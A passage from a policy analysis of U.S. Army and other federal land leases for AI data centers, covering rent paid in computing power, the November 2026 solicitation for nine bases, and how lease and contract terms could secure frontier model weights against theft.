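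The U.S. Army expected the first part of the Fort Bliss project to be running in fiscal 2027, which ends on September 30, 2027, and the first part of the Dugway project in fiscal 2029. If the Fort Bliss lease were signed at the end of 2026, the developer would have nine months to meet that date. With so little time, it would tend to choose a standard design over shielded rooms or isolated networks, which have to be planned from the start. CyrusOne has more time to include these features at Dugway if a tenant or the Army asks for them.

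### What the Army might get

Nieberg describes the exchange as land in return for access to computing power, but the Army's March announcement was vaguer. ExecutiveGov reports that Marc Andersen, the assistant secretary who oversees the program's investments, said the Army could gain classified computing capacity and "surge support" in national emergencies. None of these accounts gives a number of chips, a price or a start date.

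Classified capacity would give the Army a secure room for daily use, while surge support would give it extra machines at short notice. Surge support would need a priority-use clause in the lease or a separate contract. If the Army wants its emergency computing to be classified, the companies have to build the secure room in advance.

李 reports that the developers would bear no land cost. The January notice requires rent of at least fair market value, so this can be true only in the sense that a company might pay all its rent in kind. Computing power would cover part or all of the rent, which the leasing law seems to allow. The lease's value therefore sets the minimum amount of computing the Army is owed.

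In answers to investors, the Army said it prefers rent paid in goods or services that it "would otherwise have to procure itself", and computing meets that description. When DefenseScoop asked about the January request, Jason Walter, an economist at the University of Tulsa, called the option of payment in kind "concerning" and said it could worsen problems with local taxes and infrastructure.

The Army also points investors to Lake City Army Ammunition Plant in Missouri as a model. A private operator runs the plant and sells ammunition commercially when the lines are free, but the Army owns the factory and so sets production priorities. At Fort Bliss, the lessee or its tenants will own everything except the land, so the Army will have only the priority that the contracts give it.

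### An illustration of rent paid in computing power

The Army has not published an appraisal of either site, and the companies have not published prices for computing there, so the land value, rent rate and chip price used here are assumptions chosen to show the scale. If the land at Fort Bliss is worth $10,000 an acre and the annual rent is 6 percent of its value, the rent is 1,384 × $10,000 × 0.06, or about $830,000 a year. One AI chip at $2 an hour costs $17,520 for a year of continuous use. The rent would equal the price of running about 47 chips for a year, or roughly six eight-chip servers.

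The rent is about 0.04 percent of a $2 billion investment. Six servers could run a moderately large model for some Army offices, but they could not train a frontier model, which takes tens of thousands of chips.

Land prices are the least certain part of this estimate, so it is worth varying them.

| Assumed value per acre | Rent per year at 6 percent | Chips running all year at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
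| $10,000 | $830,400 | 47 |
| $50,000 | $4,152,000 | 237 |
| $200,000 | $16,608,000 | 948 |

The land would have to be worth about $211,000 an acre to keep 1,000 chips running. An appraiser might justify a high value for a site with a large power connection and few legal obstacles, but much of that value at Fort Bliss will come from the power plant that the lessee has to build. Rivals could also bid the rent above the appraised minimum, but the Army chose its partners before it had settled the terms, and a company in exclusive negotiations faces no competing bids.

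The Army could get more computing for its rent by taking the rent as a discount. If the lessee sold computing to the Army at 20 percent below the market price and counted the difference as rent, $830,400 would cover the discount on 237 chips. The Army would pay the remaining $3.3 million a year under a separate procurement contract, because that sum exceeds the legal cap on payments under a lease.

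What the Army receives also depends on whether the lease states the debt in computing hours or in dollars. If the lease requires 47 chips' worth of hours every year, the Army bears the risk that prices fall. If it requires $830,400 of computing a year at current prices, and prices fall by 20 percent a year, the same rent would pay for about 145 chips after five years. The Army would want the dollar version for most of the lease, though it would receive less computing whenever a shortage raised prices.

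A lessee would prefer to pay its rent in computing hours that it cannot sell. Running an otherwise idle chip overnight costs little beyond electricity, so a company could cover $2 of rent for perhaps 20 cents in extra cost. The Army could get more hours this way, but they would suit only work that can wait. In an emergency, the Army would need the chips when other customers wanted them most.

A hypothetical $10 million secure room for the Army's classified servers would cost as much as 12 years of rent at the lowest land price in the table, not counting the cost of computing.

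By these calculations, rent alone probably cannot pay for the classified and emergency capacity that Andersen described, unless the land is far more valuable than it looks or the companies give much more than the minimum. The Army would have to buy most of its computing. The lease could still guarantee that the capacity is available to buy, which costs the lessee less than supplying it for free.

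### The turn to power plants

In February 2026 the Army launched the Strategic Capital Initiative to attract private money to its bases. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Army's Strategic Capital Initiative Gains Momentum* (2026) reports that the initiative drew more than 200 responses and that the Army considered about 120 of them viable. The first leases, all conditional, went to companies that process minerals such as graphite and lithium. For these leases too, the Army prefers to collect rent in kind, for example as processed minerals.

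The minerals deals look better in that comparison because the Army can store a refinery's output for later use and check its weight and purity on delivery. Computing time is lost if nobody uses it. An Army unit without the staff, software or approval to run its work on a lessee's machines would receive nothing, even though the hours would still count as rent.

The U.S. Army's *Army launches tranche II of Strategic Capital Initiatives focused on energy resilience* (2026) describes the second round, a request published on June 15 for power plants at seven bases in the eastern United States. The plants would sell electricity to the commercial grid in normal times and supply the bases during an outage. In September the Army made conditional awards at six bases. The request did not include data centers, but stricter versions of several of its terms appeared in November.

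### The November request for nine bases

The Army published its third request on November 19. According to J News Network, it covers Fort Bragg and Fort Hood again, along with Fort McCoy in Wisconsin, Fort Rucker in Alabama, Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington, Pine Bluff Arsenal, and the Army depots at Blue Grass in Kentucky, Sierra in California and Tooele in Utah. This time a company may propose a power plant with or without a data center, but the Army will not consider a data center without a power plant.

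National Law Review describes this as a shift in emphasis from data centers to energy. The table compares the three requests, based on the January notice and accounts by Strategic Partnerships and Holland & Knight.

| | January | June | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bases offered | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Data center | Required | Not included | Optional, and preferred alongside a power plant |
| Generation on site | At least 100 megawatts | Required | Required |
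| Lease | 50 years | Up to 50 years | 25 years, renewable if justified |
| Rent | Fair market value or more, in cash or in kind | Fair market value or more, preferably in kind | Fair market value or more, preferably in kind; backup power is compulsory |
| Backup power for the base | Not reported | After an outage of more than four hours, for at least 14 days | Within one hour of an outage, for at least 14 days and preferably up to 90 |
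| Outcome | Two conditional selections | Conditional awards at six bases | Bids due January 18, 2027 |

The Army will not evaluate a proposal that fails the one-hour and 14-day test. The preference for 90 days fits new Pentagon rules, reported by Cook, that require most bases to be able to run on their own for at least three months. The lessee must also build any upgrades the base needs to receive the power. The published accounts of the request describe no computing or model security requirement that would similarly exclude a proposal from evaluation.

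Any rent the lessee pays in backup power also reduces what it can pay in computing. If the switches, lines and spare generators cost a lessee $20 million, that is $800,000 a year over 25 years, nearly all the rent in the Fort Bliss illustration. The parcels on offer in November are mostly smaller. TechRadar's *The US Army is handing out land for new AI data centers* gives 358 acres at Blue Grass, 385 at Fort Bragg and 903 at Fort Rucker, and one of the three parcels at Tooele has only 36. At $10,000 an acre, the Fort Bragg land would bring in about $231,000 a year. If the Army credits backup power at its full cost, the lessee may have no rent left to pay in computing.

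The Army does not promise to buy any power or computing, so developers must find other customers for both. This is a problem for the Army's first preference, a hardened, physically isolated campus built to Intelligence Community Directive 705, the standard for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. Only government agencies, their contractors and the cloud companies that serve them need such a building, so a developer would be borrowing heavily to build for the government without a commitment from the Army.

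Holland & Knight describes the intended use as "Top Secret/Impact Level 6 workloads". The pairing is odd because Impact Level 6 is the Defense Department's cloud category for information classified up to Secret. A bidder would need to ask which level to design for, since the stricter one costs more.

Such a campus, if built, would come closer to SL5, the top of RAND's scale, than anything else proposed under these solicitations. The building would protect a commercial model kept there as well as it protected government data. But the Army's preference concerns the construction of the site and is not a requirement, so a bidder can propose a less secure building and still compete.

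The Army's second preference is a very large AI or high-performance computing facility. The request targets a power usage effectiveness of 1.15 or less, meaning that the whole site uses at most 15 percent more electricity than its computers alone. Paducah's ratio would be 1.5 if all its power beyond computing capacity went to overheads. The published accounts include no similar target for protecting model weights at such a facility.

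The request also favors carrier-neutral sites, where any telecommunications company can connect. Commercial tenants like having a choice of networks, but each new line is another path for data to leave, which makes the campus harder to isolate.

The lease will contain four sets of cybersecurity rules, according to Holland & Knight. The Defense Department's certification scheme and its rules on "covered defense information" protect sensitive military data that a company holds. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act governs the systems that agencies use or have others run for them. The fourth set covers industrial control systems, the computers that operate equipment such as generators and circuit breakers. It could help tenants, since an attacker who shut down the power plant or the cooling would also stop their work. Probably none of the four would apply to the model weights of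 a commercial AI company that handles no government data.

The supply-chain rules are stricter than the ownership test, which applies to the bidder, and reach further down the contract chain. Bidders must identify their domestic and foreign sources, avoid materials from foreign entities of concern, and exclude prohibited companies entirely. Federal restrictions on batteries may apply to every tier of supplier. The rules cover what goes into the project, so they may not apply to servers that a tenant installs later unless the lease includes tenant equipment.

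Some of the sites are under exclusive federal jurisdiction, which limits what state and local governments can regulate there, according to the National Law Review. The lease therefore has to cover more of what local rules cover elsewhere, and the published terms are detailed on water, decommissioning and power. Before disturbing the land, lessees must post a bond or letter of credit to cover removal of the project, and the equipment's resale value cannot be used to reduce the amount.

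TechRadar reports that documents for Fort McCoy, Fort Hood and Joint Base Lewis-McChord later disappeared from the public listing. Site tours ran from November 30 to December 17. Companies have until January 6, 2027 to submit questions and until January 18 to submit proposals. The Army must finish its environmental review before it signs a lease. A bidder can't change the sample lease, but it can ask whether the cybersecurity rules cover a tenant's model weights, and the Army's answer would apply at all nine bases.

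## Arguments over using land to obtain security

The Energy Department, Air Force and Army solicitations require little protection for model weights, although several think tanks had urged the government to ask for much more. They proposed that the government provide land, faster permits and help with power to companies that agreed to guard their models better than they otherwise would. The main doubts are whether federal land is valuable enough to get companies to make such promises, and whether a property developer's promise can protect a model that belongs to someone else.

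### The case for a trade

*Unlocking Federal Lands for AI Compute Infrastructure* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024), published a month before the Biden order, recommends competitive leases and performance-based incentives to steer private projects toward public aims. It argues that AI data centers need stricter security than conventional ones because some of their work is sensitive.

In early 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposed "Special Compute Zones", where federal agencies would help companies build clusters (linked groups of AI computers) of at least five gigawatts, about 50 times the size of the largest at the time. The government would speed up permits and help finance power plants. In return, the "builders, operators, and users" of the data centers would have to invest in enough security to stop the most sophisticated attackers.

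IFP argues that AI developers that weigh only their own losses will spend too little on security, which is a market failure. If a foreign state steals a model, the developer loses part of its commercial lead, but the public suffers if that state uses the model against the country. Competition makes this worse, because a company that pays for protection against China's best hackers may fall behind rivals that don't. The government could offset some of the money and time spent on security by offering faster access to power in return.

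Access to power gives the government useful leverage because AI data centers cost far more to build than to supply with electricity. IFP put the cost of building one at about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over four years, and the cost of electricity at only about $550 per chip each year. Companies therefore care much more about getting power soon than about its price. On these figures, a finished site with 100,000 chips would waste about $94 million for every month it waited for electricity. If federal help got it running four months earlier, the owner would save $375 million and could accept $300 million in extra security costs. If the help saved only two months, the owner would save about $188 million and would do better to refuse.

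IFP considered the security terms of the January 2025 order insufficient. It listed existing standards that could serve as a baseline, such as FedRAMP's high level, but also wanted the government to contribute expertise. Intelligence agencies would help screen staff, track equipment shipments and test the defenses by attacking them. They would also advise operators on foreign hacking methods, drawing on knowledge that companies can't buy.

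IFP cites as precedents the CHIPS and Science Act, which requires chipmakers that take federal money to show how they will protect their manufacturing secrets, and power grid grants that come with cybersecurity standards. In both cases the government pays the company, and under the CHIPS Act it can take the money back. A lessee pays the government, so an agency that leases land needs some other way to penalize violations. IFP mostly attached its security terms to loans and permitting help, and treated federal land as one possible location. A lease without that help offers companies less in return for accepting the terms.

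The Department of Energy asked for comments on using its land for AI infrastructure in April 2025, and two think tanks published responses in May. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) recommended that the department's solicitations require a plan for a cyberattack during extreme weather, including ways to run equipment by hand. The Center for a New American Security's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) recommended that the department develop controls that go beyond commercial standards and ask companies which practices could stop sophisticated attackers.

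Industry asked for things other than security. OpenAI (2025) wanted "predictable, easy-to-execute lease agreements", faster permits and cheap loans, and its response doesn't mention model weights. The Data Center Coalition's *DCC Comments on the Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) lists six kinds of information that bidders would need, none of them about security. A response in C3 News Magazine also calls for Special Compute Zones, but its conclusion makes "speed-to-power the overriding priority" and describes the zones as places where the department could override other permitting rules. These responses are only weak evidence for IFP's claim that companies in a race won't volunteer for strict security, because the department's list of subjects had no separate heading for security.

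### Companies that can build elsewhere

A company that dislikes the terms can build on private land. OpenAI had already started its first Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, when it wrote to the department, and it left open whether public land would speed up its work. In its report on AI infrastructure, Anthropic wanted developers to have the option of federal land "alongside private lands" when that helps with permits. *Supporting host communities key to data center success, NDS told* (Rorie, 2026) reports that a director at Microsoft's federal business, speaking at a conference in January 2026, advised NNSA to "state its value propositions" early if it wanted large cloud companies to consider its sites.

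Federal land alone saves less time than supporters hoped. Bazilian and Owens (2026), in *The Federal AI Land Rush Is an Execution Test*, conclude that a federal site removes one bottleneck, but that environmental review, power, grid connection, financing and construction remain.

RAND's 2026 study *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* estimated the cost of powering a one-gigawatt data center at 31 sites under four scenarios for generating the electricity. The sites included 12 that the Defense Department had offered for lease and 17 that belong to the Energy Department. Nearly all the sites lacked enough existing generation, and the energy infrastructure would cost about as much as the data center buildings. Southwestern sites ranked highest in most scenarios, while several northeastern sites were consistently near the bottom. The ranking changed with the size of the project and the cost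 of capital.

An earlier study, RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026), compared 17 Energy Department sites with two private data centers and three retired power plants. The private Stargate site ranked among the top three. A company with access to such a site has little reason to accept costly conditions on federal land.

If strict security terms deter bidders, the best response is to offer more than land. An agency could combine a site with a completed environmental review, a reserved grid connection or a federal loan, and limit the package to bidders that accept the terms. RAND recommends that agencies screen sites for energy costs and grid access before they issue solicitations. This screening would also show agencies which sites are valuable enough that bidders would accept strict terms. Dropping the terms does not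 guarantee bidders either, as the Air Force found at Arnold.

Even a generous package may mostly attract companies that would have protected their models anyway, such as those hoping to sell to the military. The other companies would continue the race that worries IFP. IFP wanted zones with tens or even hundreds of gigawatts, enough to cover much of the industry. The Energy Department's plans for Portsmouth, Paducah and Savannah River total 12.8 gigawatts, about a tenth of the worldwide growth in AI data center capacity that IFP forecast over five years. The terms at these sites would protect the models there but would not change what most of the industry spends on security.

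Security requirements also compete with other demands on the same land. AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* calls for binding renewable energy requirements and would exclude oil, gas and nuclear power, which would rule out the gas plant planned for Paducah. Each condition makes the land less valuable to bidders, so an agency that asks for clean power, local jobs, high rent and the best protection for model weights will probably have to accept less of each.

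### Lenders

INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association whose members build fiber networks and provide cloud services, gave the Energy Department an example of terms that lenders will refuse. One member was negotiating a property sale with the Federal Aviation Administration, and the agreement would have let the agency take the property back through eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use. The member argued that no lender would finance the project on those terms, and after long negotiations the agency dropped the clause.

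The government normally has to pay for property that it takes by eminent domain. A lessee evicted for a security breach would probably receive nothing, so lenders have more reason to fear eviction under a security clause than eminent domain. INCOMPAS asked for leases of at least 50 years. The Data Center Coalition asked for 99 years, or for easy renewals without competition if the law did not allow leases that long.

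Eviction is a poor remedy for the theft of model weights because it does not recover them. A security clause is most useful before a model arrives, when the agency can inspect the building and refuse an unsuitable tenant. Lenders can accept such checks more easily because the checks apply before the rent starts and follow criteria the borrower can read in advance.

After that, the agency can penalize only the tenant that broke the rules. Suppose ten tenants pay equal rent and the total is 1.4 times the investor's annual loan payments. If the agency suspends one tenant, the rent falls to 1.26 times the payments, and the investor can still repay the loan. At a campus with only one tenant, a suspension would stop all the rent, so the lease could instead require the tenant to move its most capable models to a better-protected site until it has fixed the problem. The lessee could also post a bond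 against security breaches. Several solicitations already require a bond for removing the buildings.

The security terms of a long lease can become outdated. The Data Center Coalition reports that operators replace their computers every three to five years. A lease could give the lender 50 years of certainty about the land and let the agency update the security standard each time a tenant replaces its hardware. The tenant would be buying new machines anyway, so better-protected ones would cost it relatively little extra. But the tenant could also leave at that point, so an agency that demands too much could end up with an empty building.

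### An investor, a cloud company and an AI company

The developer can't control what its tenants do. Suppose an investment firm leases land from the Army and puts up a building. A cloud company rents the building and fills it with its own servers. An AI company then rents 50,000 chips from the cloud company for a year to train a new model, saving a checkpoint every few hours. The table shows the clauses that each contract would need, along with a fourth agreement between the Army and the AI company.

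| Contract | What the company making the promises controls | Clauses needed to protect the weights | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land lease: Army and investor | Fence, guards, building, power and cooling | A named security standard for the building; entry for inspectors; no tenant without the Army's approval and signed security terms | The Army |
| Building lease: investor and cloud company | Servers, network, storage and technicians | Encrypted checkpoints; limits on outgoing data; screening of administrators; activity logs; a duty to put the terms in every customer contract | The investor, and the Army if the lease gives it that right |
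| Computing contract: cloud company and AI company | Weights, encryption keys and researchers' accounts | Declaration of models above a set capability; a second person's approval before weights leave the site; reports of theft; deletion of checkpoints at the end | The cloud company, and the Army if the contract gives it that right |
| Security agreement: Army and AI company | The same as in the computing contract | The AI company's duties as direct promises to the Army; direct reports; independent audits | The Army |

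The Army can enforce every promise in the land lease, but the investor controls only the building. If the lease requires the investor to "ensure" that models are secure, the Army can blame the investor after a theft but will have done little to prevent it. The most useful promise the investor can make is about whom it lets in.

The cloud company runs the machines, so its duties matter more. The investor can enforce them but has little reason to, because a dispute would put the rent that repays its loan at risk. The investor probably also has no staff who could spot a badly configured network. The lease on the building can solve this by giving the Army the right to enforce the security terms. American law generally lets an outsider enforce a contract that clearly gives it this right.

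The cloud company and the AI company make promises to each other. The AI company would lose most if a technician stole the weights, so it has a strong incentive to hold the cloud company to its duties. Nobody in the chain has a similar incentive to police the AI company's staff. If an AI company researcher leaked a checkpoint, the cloud company would lose nothing, and enforcing the promises would mean acting against a valuable customer. This is the main reason for the Army to have its own agreement with the AI company.

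Suppose a hacker uses a researcher's account to copy a checkpoint to a server abroad. If each contract allows three days to report a theft to the next party in the chain, the Army could hear about it nine days after the AI company does. With the direct agreement, the Army could hear within a day. Investigators could identify the account from the logs, provided that the cloud company had to keep them and hand them over.

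If the cloud company left the security terms out of the computing contract, the AI company has not broken any promise. The Army can claim against the investor if the lease made the investor responsible for its tenants, and the investor can claim against the cloud company. These claims may take years to pay out, and cloud contracts commonly limit damages to far less than the cost of training a frontier model.

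The Army's right to approve tenants may not cover a customer that only buys computing time. The building lease can cover such customers by barring the cloud company from running any model above the set capability level until the model's owner has signed the security agreement. The same rule should apply to companies that buy computing in bulk and resell it, since each reseller adds another contract that can omit the security terms.

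A large AI company might rent chips elsewhere rather than give the Army direct rights over its security. That is another reason to settle the terms before any tenant signs.

### Whether a landlord can inspect

These clauses help only if someone can tell whether the companies follow them. A base's real estate office and security force normally have no one who can judge how a cluster stores checkpoints.

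No other agency is clearly responsible for data center security. *Securing the Stack* (2026), from the think tank American Security Project, notes that data centers are not one of the 16 sectors the government designates as critical infrastructure. As a result, no federal agency is assigned to analyze new risks to them or lead the response to an attack. No federal rule requires background checks on people with access to AI data centers, and FedRAMP applies only to federal systems. Companies rarely report physical break-ins because no rule requires it. As of June 2026, the government had not produced the high-security standards that the AI Action Plan called for, so an agency could not cite them in a lease.

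One reply is that agencies without the expertise to judge a data center's security could get it from other agencies. IFP says that the Energy and Defense Departments have experience in designing secure clusters, and that the National Security Agency could help define the threats and test the designs. It wanted a team drawn from several agencies to attack data centers regularly and report the weaknesses. A base commander would then need only to read the team's findings and enforce the lease. But such a team would need money and scarce experts, and AI companies would worry about officials seeing their trade secrets. A lease could instead require the lessee to pay an independent, agency-approved firm to test the data center. The agency should choose the firm itself, because the firm would depend on the lessee for its fee.

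Some terms need less inspection than others. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies recommended software bills of materials, which list every component in a program, including those from outside suppliers. When researchers find a flaw in a component, an inspector can search the lists to see which sites use it. The foundation proposed a similar list for AI systems, covering the model's design, training data and outside dependencies. Such lists reduce the need for visits, but the agency would have to protect them well because they would help a thief.

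The people who can enter a site are easier to check than its software, and they are a large part of the risk. The American Security Project cites industry surveys in which breaches by insiders were five times as common as breaches by outsiders.

RAND's study recommends that the government write formal guidelines for data center partnerships, covering security responsibilities, the allocation of risk, local engagement and the removal of the project. The recommendation draws on a workshop in which 14 people from government and industry worked through a crisis at a fictional, federally approved site. In the exercise, local opposition, lawsuits and disputes over infrastructure grew into overlapping legal, political and security crises.

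A workshop of this size can show what experienced people worry about, but not that security clauses work. Most of the study also concerns energy. Still, guidelines would let agencies write the clauses once instead of negotiating them at every site. They would help most with land that agencies have not yet leased, such as the nine bases in the Army's November offer. At Portsmouth, the companies would have to agree to any change.

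### Copies held elsewhere

Perfect protection at one site may achieve little if other copies of the weights are easier to steal. IFP expected clusters of the size it proposed to span several data centers, which would probably all hold a copy of the model during training. Suppose a company keeps its weights at five sites, each with a 4 percent chance of a theft each year, independent of the others. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18.5 percent. If a strict lease cuts the risk at one site to 1 percent, the combined risk falls only to about 15.9 percent. It may not fall at all if the thieves can pick the weakest site.

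An agency can attach the security duties to the model, so that the AI company has to protect every copy of any model it trains on federal land. For copies on private land, the agency would have to rely on an auditor that the company lets in. IFP also wanted the government to help design secure network connections between data centers, which would protect models moving between them.

A strict lease can also improve security at the company's other sites. If the lease requires a second person to approve any export of weights, the company will probably find it simpler to adopt the rule everywhere than to run two systems. The same applies to rules for screening staff and managing encryption keys. Shielded rooms and guarded buildings protect only the site that has them. An agency that expects copies of the weights to exist at other sites should therefore prioritize terms that change how the whole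 company works.

Other routes apply to the AI company directly, wherever it keeps its models. CAISI's voluntary agreements put the government in contact with developers, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Pushes White House For Major Energy Buildout* reports that OpenAI wants CAISI strengthened as the federal hub for evaluating frontier models. But testing a model's capabilities does not show how well its owner protects it. Federal purchasing terms are enforceable, but they apply only to companies that do business with the government and mainly protect government data. OpenAI's proposal for a "Classified Stargate", in which private investors would pay for data centers that the government accredits for classified work, would apply stricter rules to whole buildings. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish a framework covering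 how they secure unreleased weights, but lets them choose the level of protection. The White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 provides for internal controls and an outside auditor, according to the Associated Press, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An agency could make part of it binding by requiring AI companies on its land to share the auditor's findings on weight security.
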